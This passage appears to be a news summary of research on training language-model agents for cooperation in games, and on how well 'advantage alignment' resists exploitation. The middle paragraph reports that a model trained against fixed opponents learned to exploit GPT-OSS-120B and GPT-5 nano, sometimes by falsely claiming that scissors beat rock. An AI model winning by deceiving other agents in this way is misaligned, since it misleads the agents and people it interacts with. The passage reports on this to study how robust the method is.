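The "cooperative" models learned to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs, which left them open to exploitation. Advantage alignment gained less from cooperation but was much better protected against exploitation, and it somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators.

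In a harder test, the researchers fixed one player's policy and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against it. The new model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. In a single run, another model learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in a similar way. Both targets used low reasoning effort, so stronger models, or the same models reasoning for longer, might resist such tricks. The new model learned to cooperate with the advantage-alignment agents, which are like the earlier Godfather in this respect.

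The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight runs with Qwen ended in greedy play. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text, although the researchers hadn't tuned the settings for that model. Training also requires information about the other player's payoffs, which separate companies might not want to share. The finished agent doesn't need this information, but the evidence that it resists exploitation comes from tests against particular opponents in two-player games, and there is no guarantee for the worst case.
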